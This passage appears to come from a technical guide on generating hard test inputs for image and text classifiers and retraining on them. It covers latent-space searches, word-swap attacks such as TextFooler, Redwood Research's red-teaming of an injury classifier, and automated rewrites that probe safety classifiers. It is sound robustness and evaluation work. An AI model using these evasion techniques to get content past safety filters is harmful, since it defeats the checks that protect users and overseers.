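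In Collins and colleagues' tests of NatADiff, FID also worsened as they strengthened the guidance towards a wrong answer. Between the weakest and strongest of four settings, the share of images that fooled the classifier used for guidance rose from 38% to 96%, and FID rose from 233.5 to 319.0. Each setting had only 50 images, so the FID values are useful only for comparison with one another. *AdvDiff* (2023) likewise reports unrealistic images when the adversarial guidance is extremely strong.

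NatADiff has a second control, which sets how much of the wrong class to blend into the picture, and the automatic scores were a misleading guide to setting it. As Collins and colleagues raised it from 0 to 0.5, the share of images that changed a classifier's answer rose from 52% to 70%, averaged over nine classifiers, and FID, measured against ordinary photographs, improved from 67.7 to 61.7. However, when they inspected the pictures, some contained objects from both classes and others showed only the wrong class. An image that shows only the wrong class can still look like an excellent photograph, so it need not worsen FID. It also counts as fooling almost any good classifier, even though the classifier's answer is correct. Collins and colleagues chose a setting of 0.2, where they saw neither problem, and noted that the best value seemed to differ between pairs of classes.

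Even an image-quality score may not have a fixed meaning. *TestifAI* (2026), which tests networks on combinations of image changes, gives examples of recognisable and unrecognisable images with the same KID, a measure similar to FID.

### Improving more than one measure

Even if tuning one search method involves a trade-off, a different method may produce better results overall. In the HyNeA study, people judged that 79% of HyNeA's ImageNet images had kept their label, compared with 46% for the framework of Maryam and colleagues and 29% for Mimicry. The images' average realism ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.75, 0.44 and 0.39 respectively. HyNeA's images were also the most diverse. Only 20 people took part. The three tools also used different generators, so some of HyNeA's lead may come from its newer diffusion model.

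Duan and colleagues also report that their method found 2,982 changed predictions on one MNIST classifier, compared with 2,451 for Mimicry. Its images were closer to their seeds, as measured by an independent image model, and it found a wider range of wrong answers. But nobody checked whether the images had kept their labels, which matters for the diversity figure. If a search turned one 9 into each of the nine other digits, it would get the highest possible score for variety of wrong answers, even if the classifier read every digit correctly.

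Limits on pixel change sometimes exclude realistic images while keeping out few unrealistic ones. Vekariya and colleagues dropped the usual limits from their tests because fog, motion blur or a change of light can exceed them and still resemble real camera conditions. They also capped alterations at about 100 per seed, which spread the effort over more seeds and increased diversity without permitting stronger changes to the images. Any cap between 50 and 250 worked about equally well.

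### Choosing a setting from a pilot run

Before the pilot, the evaluator should decide which conditions are mandatory and how the failures will be used. An evaluator who wants to know what kinds of mistakes a classifier makes needs varied failures and can tolerate more rejected images. If the goal is to collect 50 clear examples for a demonstration, the evaluator may prefer a high acceptance rate, even if the examples are similar.

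The pilot should vary one control at a time, with about five settings from loose to tight, the same seeds for each, and an unconstrained run for comparison. Any setting that degrades the generator's ordinary output can be dropped immediately. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now* (2023) describes a check for this that takes little compute. It measures how well a strong classifier recognises 50 generated images per class, and uses the spread of the classifier's internal features to measure diversity. This check suits images generated before the search, because a low score on the failures themselves could mean either that the images are unrecognisable or that the strong classifier makes the same mistake as the classifier being tested.

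For each remaining setting, the evaluator runs the search until it has 25 misclassified images. Raters then check the images from all the settings in one shuffled batch, using the rating procedure described earlier. With five settings and three raters, this takes 375 judgements, or about 45 minutes at seven seconds each. The results should include a measure of diversity as well as the usual counts. If this measure is a count, such as the number of different wrong answers, the evaluator should compare settings on equal numbers of confirmed failures, because a larger set usually gives a higher count.

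Any setting that is worse than another on every measure can then be dropped. In the MNIST results of Merabishvili and colleagues, ψ = 0.5 had fewer accepted images, a lower yield and less diversity than ψ = 0.6. Using no truncation was likewise worse than ψ = 0.8 on all three measures. The main choice left was between the adaptive rule, which gave more variety and a higher yield per seed, and a fixed ψ of 0.6, which had the highest acceptance. With 25 images per setting, two acceptance counts have to differ by about seven before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so smaller differences should not decide the choice. If several settings are too close to separate, the loosest is usually the best choice because it leaves more of the latent space open to the search.

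The winning setting's yield will probably look a little better in the pilot than it really is, because luck helps decide which setting wins. The evaluator should estimate that yield again in the main run, using new seeds. Part of the main run, perhaps a fifth, is also worth spending on a looser setting, because a tightly limited search cannot find failures outside its limits, however long it runs, and the pilot results won't show what it missed. The SAGE results suggest that a new classifier needs a new pilot. A class that looks very different from those in the first pilot may need one too.

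## Generating hard inputs for text classifiers

A text classifier might label film reviews as positive or negative, or forum posts as hateful or harmless. Its mistakes are in one respect harder to search for than an image classifier's, because text has no equivalent of faint pixel noise. A word can't be changed slightly in the way a pixel can be made 1% brighter, since nothing lies between "good" and "great". Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that two different passages are never entirely indistinguishable. Even a one-word edit is visible, and adding "not" can reverse the correct label.

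### Swapping words

Gradients can still suggest edits. A neural text classifier splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers called an embedding. Backpropagation gives the gradient of the loss for each embedding, so a program can estimate what a swap would do:

change in loss ≈ (new embedding − old embedding) · ∇L

HotFlip, a widely used attack, looks for the swaps that it estimates will most increase the classifier's loss. The estimate ignores meaning and grammar, so the best-scoring replacement may be a word that makes no sense in the sentence.

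TextFooler, which doesn't need the classifier's weights, replaces the most influential words with others that have similar embeddings, but words with similar embeddings can differ in meaning. In one review, TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier then labelled the review negative, which may well be the correct label for the edited text. Morris and colleagues asked people whether TextFooler's edits preserved the meaning, on a scale where 4 meant "agree", and the average answer was 3.28. When the researchers tightened the limits on similarity and grammar to match human judgement, the attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

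In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) showed 378 people the output of nine word-swapping attacks on sentiment classifiers. People gave the original label to 72% of the altered texts and 89% of the unaltered ones, so the attacks account for about 17 of the 28 percentage points of disagreement on the altered texts. They also identified 60% of the altered texts as the work of a computer.

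An often-repeated figure overstates how often word swaps change a text's meaning or mislead annotators. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) filtered the output of many attacks to build a benchmark, and the figure in its abstract is around 90%. On film reviews, filtering cut the average success rate from 63% to 6%. But by the paper's breakdown, automatic filters had removed 60–80% of the examples before anyone read them, mostly for failing to fool two further classifiers or for changing too many words. People then rejected 30–40% of the rest because raters disagreed and 20–30% because the label had changed. Between 30% and 50% of the texts that people read therefore survived, a yield similar to those of the image searches.

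Fluency remains a problem for this family of attacks. *LBA* (2026) compares five attacks that use only the classifier's labels, and GPT-4o rated between 28% and 38% of the altered film reviews as fluent.

### Writing a new text

A language model can serve as the decoder and generate a whole new input. It writes text one token at a time, and choosing a token is a discrete step, so an ordinary gradient cannot pass back through the finished text as it does through an image decoder. Evaluators therefore usually steer the model through its prompt, for example by giving it a class and some keywords. *ToxiGen* (2022) describes another approach, in which a toxicity classifier influences the choice of words during generation.

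Gabriel, Palangi and Choi (2022), in *NaturalAdversaries*, used keywords that had influenced the classifier under test. One of their two tasks was natural language inference, where the classifier decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Their example of a contradiction is "It was sunny outside" followed by "it was too dark to see anything outside". The method has three steps:

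1. **Find the key tokens.** An attribution method scores each token by how much it contributed to the classifier's decision. Integrated gradients does this with the classifier's weights. LIME needs only predictions: it removes words at random and fits a simple linear model to the results. Suppose the top tokens are "sunny" and "dark".
2. **Train the generator.** GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, receives the key tokens and the label of each training text and learns to write the text.
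3. **Reverse the label.** The program gives GPT-2 the same key tokens with a different label, here "follows". A suitable result might be "The sunny morning ended when dark clouds arrived" followed by "The sky grew dark". A classifier that had learned to treat "sunny" and "dark" as a contradiction would get this pair wrong.

The researchers tested 150 texts from each method, with three raters per text. The second task was detecting hate speech.

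| Task | Method | Judged natural | Fooled the target classifier | Fooled another classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | TextFooler | 53% | 69% | 59% |
| Hate speech | HotFlip | 27% | 30% | 55% |
| Hate speech | NaturalAdversaries, LIME | 67% | 30% | 55% |
| Hate speech | NaturalAdversaries, gradients | 73% | 21% | 36% |
| Inference | TextFooler | 57% | 57% | 46% |
| Inference | HotFlip | 64% | 33% | 38% |
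| Inference | NaturalAdversaries, LIME | 73% | 31% | 43% |
| Inference | NaturalAdversaries, gradients | 89% | 27% | 42% |

The generated texts were more natural than TextFooler's but fooled the target classifier less often. If naturalness and success were independent, about 37% of TextFooler's hate-speech texts would be both natural and misclassified, compared with 20% for the LIME version and 15% for the gradient version. On the inference task, the figures would be 32%, 23% and 24%. TextFooler would still have the highest share on both tasks, unless the swaps that fooled the classifier were also the ones that sounded odd, which is quite likely.

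The hate-speech labels are also uncertain, because a text counted as toxic if any of its three raters said so. If each rater independently flagged 10% of harmless texts by mistake, this rule would label 27% of them toxic, and a classifier that correctly passed them would appear to have failed. Both datasets also consist of texts that people wrote to fool classifiers, so GPT-2 learned from unusually hard material. An evaluator who starts from ordinary reviews or posts might find fewer failures, but GPT-2 is now very old, and a current model would presumably write more natural text.

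### Imitating human adversaries

Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023), in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, deliberately used such human-written texts. They took 16,900 inference examples from the first round of a project in which people tried to fool a classifier, and trained T5, another language model, to write similar ones.

The simpler method, direct imitation, trains T5 to reproduce the second sentence a person wrote, given the first sentence and the intended label. The other method, ICE, adds a small classifier that checks the text as T5 generates it. Before each new token, the program adjusts T5 to make the intended label more likely. ICE mostly recombines phrases from its training examples. For example, it combined a sentence about Nassau County's growing population with one about the Crystal Mountain Resort into a claim that Crystal Mountain's population had grown.

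The researchers labelled 100 texts from each method themselves and measured how often the correctly labelled ones fooled the original classifier. Multiplying the two rates gives a yield per generated text:

| Method | Correct label | Fooled the classifier, of those | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 51% | 96% | 49% |
| Direct imitation | 39% | 76% | 30% |
| ICE | 78% | 78% | 61% |

Yield was a poor guide to usefulness. Training a classifier on the first human round alone gave 32.5% accuracy on the second round. Adding texts from direct imitation raised this to 39.1% and adding ICE's texts raised it to 43.4%, while adding TextFooler's lowered it to 27.9%. Direct imitation helped more than TextFooler despite having the lowest yield and the worst labels. Sinha and colleagues do not know why, but one possible reason is that TextFooler's failures depend on wording that people seldom use.

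The generators need human-written inputs that fooled the classifier to learn from. With about 1,000 such examples, direct imitation still improved accuracy on later rounds, but with 500 or fewer the benefit was small or absent.

### What a failure cost Redwood Research

Finding a classifier's failures by hand can take a lot of work, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured how much it took for one classifier. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in which a language model adds a sentence to a short story and a classifier is meant to reject any sentence in which a character is injured. The researchers looked for injurious sentences that the classifier let through.

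These failures were very rare because Redwood had set the classifier to reject anything doubtful, including about a quarter of harmless texts. In a random test set of 100,033 texts, it missed 2 of the 2,447 injurious ones, which made up 0.003% of the roughly 73,000 texts it accepted. Redwood estimated that finding one failure by random sampling would require labelling about 30,000 texts and cost about $10,000. Its contractors found one every 13 minutes, for about $8, using an interface that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. At that price, the thousand examples needed for direct imitation would cost around $8,000.

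The $10,000 figure is rough because it is based on two failures. A 95% Wilson interval puts the true failure rate between about one in 130,000 and one in 10,000, so a random failure could cost from $3,000 to $44,000 to find. Even the lowest price is about 400 times the cost of a failure found by the contractors.

Most of that saving came from searching on purpose, though, rather than from the tools. Contractors without the tools needed 20 minutes per failure, which would cost about $12 at the same hourly rate. After Redwood retrained the classifier on earlier finds, the times rose to 44 minutes without the tools and 26 with them. The tools made contractors between one and a half and two times as fast. Writing as dmz (2022) in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, the paper's lead author, Daniel Ziegler, described the speed-up as twofold and called the tone of the project's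 first announcement "too positive".

The failures that were quick to find were also weaker, since most were borderline cases that implied an injury without describing one. Many contractors reused the same simple tactics. A Redwood researcher needed about 40 minutes with the tools to construct a blatant failure, in which a character's eyes explode. Separate contractors checked the labels, two reading each text and a third settling disagreements. They judged 84% of the final 1,584 rewrites injurious, so about one in six was not a failure.

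Contractors could also write sentences that the story generator would rarely produce. Random sampling avoids this problem and, as with images, is still the way to estimate an error rate.

### Automatic rewriting and safety classifiers

Language models can now do much of the rewriting that Redwood paid people to do. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (Chen and Besenk, 2026) tested classifiers for film reviews, news stories and software bug reports. Its program removes each word in turn to find the one that affects the prediction most. A language model then rewrites the text, either replacing that word with a weaker one ("superb" might become "good") or inserting a word that could mislead the classifier.

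Each rewrite must pass two automatic checks. The first uses an inference model to estimate the probability that the original implies the rewrite and vice versa, and the lower of the two probabilities must exceed 0.08. The second uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. The rewrite's perplexity may be at most e^0.3 times the original's, or about 35% higher.

On film reviews, deleting the most influential word changed one classifier's answer in 17.6% of attempts, but only 1.7% of attempts both changed the answer and passed the checks. Some of the rejected texts may still have been good tests, because people found that about 60% of those rejected by the first check had kept their label.

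People agreed that 95% of the texts that passed the first check had kept their label. Between 74% and 90% of each method's texts had kept their label before any filtering, so the check explains only part of that figure. A threshold of 0.08 is also lenient. One of the paper's examples changes "a fresh perspective" to "a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective" and passes both checks, although many readers would say that a positive remark had become negative.

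Rewriting a text to weaken a word produced a failure that passed the checks in 4.3% of attempts, compared with 1.5% for deleting a word. Rewriting took about 4.7 seconds per text instead of 0.22, so each such failure took roughly 110 seconds instead of 15. But people judged 74% of the rewritten texts both fluent and correctly labelled, compared with 19% of those with a deleted word. As with images, the slower generator is the better choice when people have to check the results.

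Similar methods can test safety classifiers, which screen messages for harmful content. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) did this for Singlish, a creole spoken in Singapore. One language model wrote candidate messages, and another examined the responses of five safety classifiers to find both missed harms and false alarms. A human reviewer discarded anything that made no sense or didn't fit local usage. This produced 293 of the benchmark's 1,341 Singlish texts, though that count doesn't show what fraction of the candidates succeeded. The other texts came from local web forums, some of them reworded.

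Three language models then labelled every text by majority vote. Their agreement with the consensus of six Singlish speakers was between 0.68 and 0.72 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. That is reasonable for a subjective task, but people should separately check the labels of inputs that fooled a classifier, as with images.

### Checking labels on text

Automatic similarity scores are a poor replacement for that check. In *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024), which altered texts for several tasks including fact-checking, people judged that only 11% of the examples had preserved the meaning, far fewer than expected from the automatic scores. About a quarter of the changes in one sample were negations. One of them kept most of the words but turned a false claim that *Grease* had no soundtrack into a true claim that it had one.

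People who write hard examples by hand also mislabel some of them. According to *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), only 58% of the human-written examples that changed a classifier's answer still had the intended sentiment when other people read them. Someone other than the writer should therefore also label each text.

Raters should choose the class without seeing the intended label, as they do for images. Asking only whether the meaning has stayed the same is not enough, because an edit can keep the meaning but change the correct class. Morris and colleagues give the example of replacing "why" with "wherefore" when the classifier separates modern from early modern English. For hate speech, raters may also need to know who is supposed to have written the text. *ToxiGen* asked about harm separately for human and machine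 authors, on the suspicion that readers judge the two by different standards.

The right standard of fluency depends on where the classifier will be used. Odd grammar in a newspaper article suggests tampering, but real forum posts often contain slang and misspellings. A perplexity check based on standard English would probably reject many genuine Singlish messages, which a safety classifier in Singapore has to handle.

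## Using the failures to diagnose and retrain the classifier

A list of confirmed failures is hard to act on. If a classifier misread 18 particular 9s, the developer still has to work out what those digits have in common, because a shared trait suggests what training data to collect or which conditions to avoid. This is easier with generated failures than with failures from an ordinary test set, because each generated failure comes with a latent vector. A program can compare the vectors number by number, and the evaluator can change one number and see the effect.

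### Directions that lower accuracy

Le Coz and colleagues looked for the latent numbers that most affected a classifier's answers. They used StyleGAN2 and their partly blurred and noisy version of MNIST. The classifier, a simple convolutional network, labelled 97% of the test digits correctly. StyleGAN2 turns its vector w into a longer list of numbers called styles, which scale the features in each layer, and a single style often controls a single visible trait. For each style sⱼ, the researchers calculated

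influence of sⱼ = average of ∂(score for the true class) / ∂sⱼ

over many generated digits. They ranked the styles by this influence. Its sign tells the evaluator whether to raise or lower the style to make the classifier do worse.

As a check, they compared each style's values in correctly and wrongly classified images. The values differed clearly for the three most influential styles, but not for three randomly chosen styles.

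Next, the researchers started from one digit and shifted one style at a time until the classifier's confidence in the true class fell to 50%, then a little further, and looked at the resulting images. Of the ten most influential styles, three added noise, three deformed the digit, three hid part of it and one made it fainter. Nobody had to name these changes in advance, and a tester who relied on a standard list of corruptions such as blur and noise would have missed the deformed shapes.

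Le Coz and colleagues then repeated the procedure for every class, starting from the class's average digit. For the 4, noise and broken strokes brought the confidence down to 50%. For the 3, the picture often turned into an 8, a 1 or a 5. The classifier was probably right to change its answer in those cases, so the direction the method found changes the true class and doesn't reveal a weakness. The paper calls all these images corner cases but reports no human ratings.

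The paper's abstract describes corner cases that combine several kinds of corruption, but each published example changes one style and keeps the rest at their average. The paper only suggests that changing many styles together could reveal new corner cases. A simple way to combine them would be to shift two influential styles by half the amount each would need alone. If the classifier's score responds roughly linearly, two half-shifts lower it about as much as one full shift, and a slightly noisy, slightly bent 4 may be more realistic than a very noisy one.

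The same directions can be used to compare classifiers. Le Coz and colleagues measured accuracy on images at increasing distances from the centre of the correctly classified ones. A classifier trained only on clean digits lost accuracy faster than one trained on the corrupted set, and 3s and 9s were harder than 0s and 7s. The measure worked best with about 100 influential styles. With most or all of the styles, accuracy no longer fell steadily with distance.

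### Clusters of hard cases

Speth, Jasper and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search*, collected the failures first and then looked for common traits. The group, at the Technical University of Munich, trained a conditional autoencoder with 16 latent values on about 39,000 photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes. Each search started from random latent values between −1 and 1 and took 20 steps of 0.05 in the direction that raised the classifier's loss, as FGSM does with pixels. No value could move more than 0.5 in total. Generating 86,000 images took about seven minutes.

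| Classifier | Wrong answers, random vectors | Wrong answers, after the search |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, plain network | 7.8% | 75.9% |
| Traffic signs, more accurate network | 1.7% | 44.2% |
| MNIST, plain network | 0.2% | 14.7% |
| MNIST, SpinalNet | 0.3% | 23.9% |

These are disagreements with the requested class, and the paper reports no human check of them. For the plain traffic-sign network, the disagreement rate ranged from 2.6% for "no entry" to 99.9% for "bicycles crossing". Speth and colleagues suggest that "no entry" and "stop" signs are easier because they were designed to stand out. Signs with few training photographs tended to have high rates. The classifier may be weak on those signs, but the autoencoder learned from the same few photographs and may also draw them badly.

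To find common traits among the failures, the program took the images for which the classifier gave the true class a low probability. It grouped their latent vectors with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense regions and leaves out isolated points. The centre of each cluster is also a latent vector, so it can be decoded into a picture of a typical failure for a person to inspect.

To test the method, the researchers deliberately trained a new classifier with a fault: the photographs with bright edges, about 10% of the total, had wrong labels. They then applied the method to "no passing" signs. The centre of one cluster, which had 385 members, was close to the average latent vector of bright-edged images, differing by at most 0.41 in any of the 16 numbers. That centre decoded into a sign with bright surroundings. The original classifier's clusters were all more than 1.09 away from the average.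 A similar test with thick-stroked digits also worked.

The search alone gave only weak evidence of the fault. In a version with 30% wrong labels, about 1,000 of 2,000 random images had bright edges, and the search raised this to about 1,200. An evaluator who only counted traits among the failures could easily have missed such a small increase, so the clustering was important.

The method also failed on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, because the autoencoder's pictures were too blurry to use. A better generator might solve that, but clustering tends to work less well with longer latent vectors.

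### Faults that pixel tests cannot show

Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021), in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, ran a larger test with planted faults, using photographs of 512 by 512 pixels. They retrained ImageNet classifiers on several hundred chosen pictures each, some deliberately mislabelled, so that each network would tell two classes apart by an irrelevant feature. For one network, they labelled pictures of palaces and castles "palace" if the sky was clear and "castle" if it was cloudy. They then confirmed on small sets of real photographs that each network had learned the intended bias.

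The researchers looked for faults by generating a picture of one class with BigGAN and altering it until the classifier confidently gave the other class. To alter it, they changed the values computed by the first six of the generator's 18 layers, which mostly control large features such as the position and shape of objects. A small change in these layers can move a dog across a lawn, altering thousands of pixels consistently. Each test image took about 0.8 minutes to make. In an earlier study by the same group, people judged that around 80% of such images still showed the original class.

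For each network, they made 100 tests in each direction and counted by hand how many showed the planted feature changing in the expected way. For example, they counted how many of the palaces that became "castles" had noticeably cloudier skies than before.

| Planted rule | From the first class to the second | From the second to the first |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf if snow, husky if grass | 68% | 36% |
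| Palace if clear sky, castle if cloudy | 67% | 73% |
| Screen if switched on, monitor if off | 48% | 32% |
| Screwdriver if sloping down, pen if sloping up | 21% | 9% |
| Mug if handle on the right, cup if on the left | 15% | 16% |
| Alp if strong colours, volcano if weak | 94% | 88% |
| German shepherd if tongue in, golden retriever if out | 25% | 34% |
| Orange if leaves, lemon if none | 69% | 11% |

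Dunn and colleagues put the figure for pixel perturbations at zero without running the comparison, but the argument for it is sound. Pixel noise may well make the biased network call a palace a castle, but the sky in the picture stays clear, so a person learns nothing about how the sky affects the network's label. In a sample of 1,000 generated tests, every change exceeded the usual limits on pixel attacks.

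The lower rates have at least two possible causes. The network may have learned a feature that correlated with the intended one, or the generator may be unable to produce the change. BigGAN readily removed leaves from around oranges but seldom added them around lemons, probably because it rarely generates lemons with leaves.

Dunn and colleagues also checked whether defences against pixel attacks fix the faults their method finds. They took test inputs made to fool two ordinary classifiers and ran them on two adversarially trained networks.

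| Tests made against | Pixel tests classified correctly | Generated tests classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4 | 53–56% | 24–27% |
| ResNet-50 | 32–36% | 22–25% |

The defended networks did better on the pixel tests than on the generated images, which suggests that the two kinds of test expose different weaknesses. The difference is much smaller for ResNet-50. Some of the difference may also be due to the roughly one in five generated images that had changed class, and some to generated images being harder for these networks in general. The networks' accuracy on the unaltered seeds would help separate these causes, but the published comparison does not report it.

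### Planted and natural faults

Unlike a natural fault, a planted fault gives the experimenter a known answer to look for, but it also makes the search easier. Speth and colleagues chose brightness and stroke thickness because their autoencoders already represented these traits and because clusters of them had appeared in the original classifiers. Dunn and colleagues used features that people can name, made each one almost completely determine the label, and knew what to look for when they counted. Someone who didn't know about the mug handles would probably miss a pattern that appears in 15 out of 100 pictures.

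There is also no count for a classifier without the fault. If castles in BigGAN's training photographs tend to have cloudier skies, turning a palace into a "castle" might darken the sky even when the classifier doesn't have the fault, and this could account for some of the 67%.

The paper's most informative result may come from EfficientNet-B4, a classifier without planted faults that was then among the most accurate ImageNet networks. Dunn and colleagues ran the same search on it with the same pairs of classes and found at least 200 failures for every pair, but the failures did not fit any simple description such as "uses the sky". The researchers think networks mostly rely on features that have no everyday name. Tests with planted faults therefore show that a method can recover a simple bias if one exists, but they give little evidence of how often real weaknesses are that simple, so the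 detection rates in the table are best read as optimistic.

An evaluator with many labelled photographs should also sort the classifier's errors on them by hand, because a network that calls every palace under a cloudy sky a castle will get plenty of ordinary test photographs wrong. Generated tests are more useful when labelled photographs are scarce, or when the evaluator wants to confirm a suspicion by changing only one feature.

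### Why realistic failures should help training

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, explain why training on realistic failures should improve ordinary accuracy, even though training on FGSM images often does not. Their argument depends on the data manifold, the comparatively small set of images that the process generating the data can produce. For handwritten digits, this set includes every shape a pen might make but almost no television static.

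An on-manifold adversarial example x̃, made from an image of class y, has to satisfy two conditions besides lying on the manifold:

f(x̃) ≠ y, and p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other class y′

The classifier f misclassifies the input, and y is still the input's most probable class under the true data distribution. The second condition expresses label preservation in terms of probability.

A realistic corner case could have appeared in the test set, so misclassifying it is an ordinary generalisation error, and whatever improves generalisation should make such cases harder to find. If the background is always black in the data, an image with faint noise there could never have come from the data, so learning to classify it correctly might not help with real images.

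The experiments support most of this. Stutz and colleagues built a dataset of the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, each shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated at random, so that they knew the manifold exactly. When they attacked the pixels and then looked for the closest image on the manifold, they nearly always got the original letter back, which means the attack had moved almost straight off the manifold. As they increased the training set from 250 to 40,000 images, test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell together, while the success rate of pixel attacks hardly changed. Results were similar on a collection of handwritten characters and, less clearly, on Fashion-MNIST.

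An image on the manifold can occur, but it may occur rarely. A latent search looks for hard images regardless of how probable they are, which is how the MNIST classifiers of Speth and colleagues could fail on 0.2–0.3% of random images but 15–24% of searched ones. Repairing a very rare failure improves the classifier, but may not noticeably raise its test accuracy.

### Accuracy after retraining

Stutz and colleagues turned the argument into a training method. It encodes each training image, finds the small latent change that most raises the loss, decodes the result and trains on it with the original label. This improved accuracy considerably on the typeface letters, especially with few training images. The benefit was smaller on handwritten characters and smaller still on Fashion-MNIST, where their generator, an autoencoder combined with a GAN, fit the data less well. They recovered the gain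 there by searching over shifts, rotations and similar transformations, which need no generator.

Yüksel and colleagues suspected that inexact encoding was the cause. If passing an image through the encoder and decoder changes it, the classifier also trains on those distortions. They used normalizing flows, which reconstruct the encoded image exactly. The table gives the accuracy on real test images of a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on 5% or all of the training set.

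| Training method | With 5% of the images | With all images |
|---|---|---|
| No added variation | 49.8% | 89.7% |
| Ordinary flips and rotations | 64.1% | 95.2% |
| Mixup, which blends pairs of images and labels | 73.4% | 95.9% |
| Latent changes, generator of Stutz and colleagues | 58.9% | 94.2% |
| Random latent changes, flow | 70.1% | 96.3% |
| Most damaging latent changes, flow | 80.4% | 96.6% |

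Searching for the most damaging change to the latent vector gained ten points more than changing it at random when data was scarce, but the two methods were almost equal with all the data. The comparison is a little unfair to the older generator, because Yüksel and colleagues ran it with default settings chosen for photographs of faces. In their Fashion-MNIST tests, they also trained the flow on the whole training set even when they trained the classifier on only a small part of it. If they did the same for CIFAR-10, some of the gain at 5% came from the extra unlabelled images.

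A new search of the same latent space still reduced the retrained classifier's accuracy to 76.4%, compared with 58.8% for a classifier with standard training and 36.2% for one trained on pixel attacks. Training on pixel attacks had made these failures more common.

More recent work uses diffusion models. Yu and colleagues added 120 RiskyDiff images per class to the original training data and retrained four networks on each dataset, three times each. They did the same with images from two rival methods and with ordinary images from the same kind of diffusion model, made without any search. These are the average accuracies over the four networks, on real images:

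| Added images | CIFAR-100 | PACS, new styles | NICO++, new settings | NICO++, familiar settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 75.0% | 71.5% | 84.3% |
| Ordinary generated images | 78.9% | 75.0% | 71.7% | 84.3% |
| AdvDiffuser | 78.3% | 75.5% | 71.7% | 81.8% |
| AdvDiff | 78.3% | 74.6% | 71.5% | 81.2% |
| RiskyDiff | 79.4% | 80.3% | 74.0% | 86.8% |

The row for ordinary generated images is the most useful control. On CIFAR-100, adding these images produced about half of RiskyDiff's one-point gain, so much of the benefit came simply from having more pictures. On PACS, where the networks were trained on paintings and tested on photographs, cartoons and sketches, RiskyDiff added five points and ordinary images added none. The researchers added every image RiskyDiff generated, including those the classifier already got right, so the figures do not measure the value of confirmed failures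 alone.

Similar gains appear in image segmentation, where a network labels every pixel. In *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations*, Briand (2024) reports that searching a simulator and using a GAN to make its images realistic gave the largest improvement among the methods compared.

### How retraining goes wrong

The most obvious danger is a wrong label. If a search turns a 9 into a 4 by opening its loop, and the image keeps the label "9", the classifier learns to misread 4s. A few hundred such images are a tiny part of a large dataset, but they all have similar shapes. Suppose the original data contains 30 real 9s with nearly open loops, and the search adds 200 images labelled "9", of which 120 really show a 4. Among images of that shape labelled "9", 120 labels are now wrong and 110 are right.

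Speth and colleagues planted a fault by mislabeling the 2% of training images with the brightest edges, which lowered accuracy on the traffic-sign test set from 89.1% to 87.8%. Mislabeling 10% lowered it to 80.8%. Scattered labeling mistakes would probably do less damage, since no visible pattern connects them. Mistakes from a search are likely to share a pattern because the search repeatedly follows the same directions.

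Yu and colleagues attribute the rival methods' losses on NICO++ to wrong labels. This is plausible, but wrong labels should also have reduced accuracy in new settings, and the same images left it unchanged. Their appendix shows how wrong labels can arise. When they raised the strength of RiskyDiff's guidance from 10 to 50, the share of images the classifier got wrong rose from 40% to 74%, but above 20 they saw many more pictures that no longer fitted their class. A developer who chose the setting with the most failures would have added these mislabelled pictures to the training set.

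Human checking removes most of these errors before training. Images that clearly changed class can be added to the training set with their new label, and ambiguous ones are best left out. Segmentation labels are harder to check because they cover every pixel. *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (2025) notes that images from one of its two GANs may not match the simulator's labels at all.

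A classifier can also learn the generator's artifacts. If every added 9 has slightly soft edges and no other class does, soft edges become evidence for "9". To prevent this, the developer can add generated images of all classes, including some that the classifier already gets right. The developer can test for the problem by passing real 4s and 7s through the encoder and decoder and checking whether the retrained classifier labels more of them "9" than before.

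This problem will not show up in results on generated images alone. After retraining with images from *DILLEMA*, a segmentation network's overlap with the correct answer rose from 72.5% to 80.3% on generated images, but only from 85.3% to 88.8% on the original test images. The result on the original images is the one that matters for use. The network had more room to improve on the generated images, but part of its larger gain there may come from familiarity with the generator. If any of the scored images were also used in training, part of the gain comes from memorizing those images.

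Failures used in training can no longer serve as test cases, and neither can their near-copies. Test images can also influence training in less obvious ways. RiskyDiff uses validation images to decide which kinds of picture to generate, and Yu and colleagues measured accuracy in familiar settings on held-out validation images. If these were the same images, the last column of the table above slightly overstates the method's performance. The columns for new styles and new settings do not have this problem.

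Even a set of failures not used in retraining can mislead. The original classifier gets all of them wrong by definition, so any other network will do better. Most of the digits that Song and colleagues made to fool one network did not fool five others. A developer could therefore retrain on the original data from a new random start, without adding any failures, and appear to have fixed most of them.

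### Keeping the two sets apart

*Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (2025) retrained classifiers on inputs selected from 90% of its adversarial examples and measured accuracy on a separate evaluation set, where some of the retraining turned out to have lowered it. A split of this kind is the minimum. For generated failures, a fuller procedure would be:

1. Set aside a collection of real, labelled images before starting. The generator's training, the search and the retraining must not use them, even as seeds or to tune a setting.
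2. Divide the seeds at random into a repair group and a test group, perhaps two to one, and run the same search on both. All images that come from one seed stay in the same group.
3. Have people label the failures from both groups without knowing which is which. If two near-duplicates fall in different groups, delete the one in the repair group.
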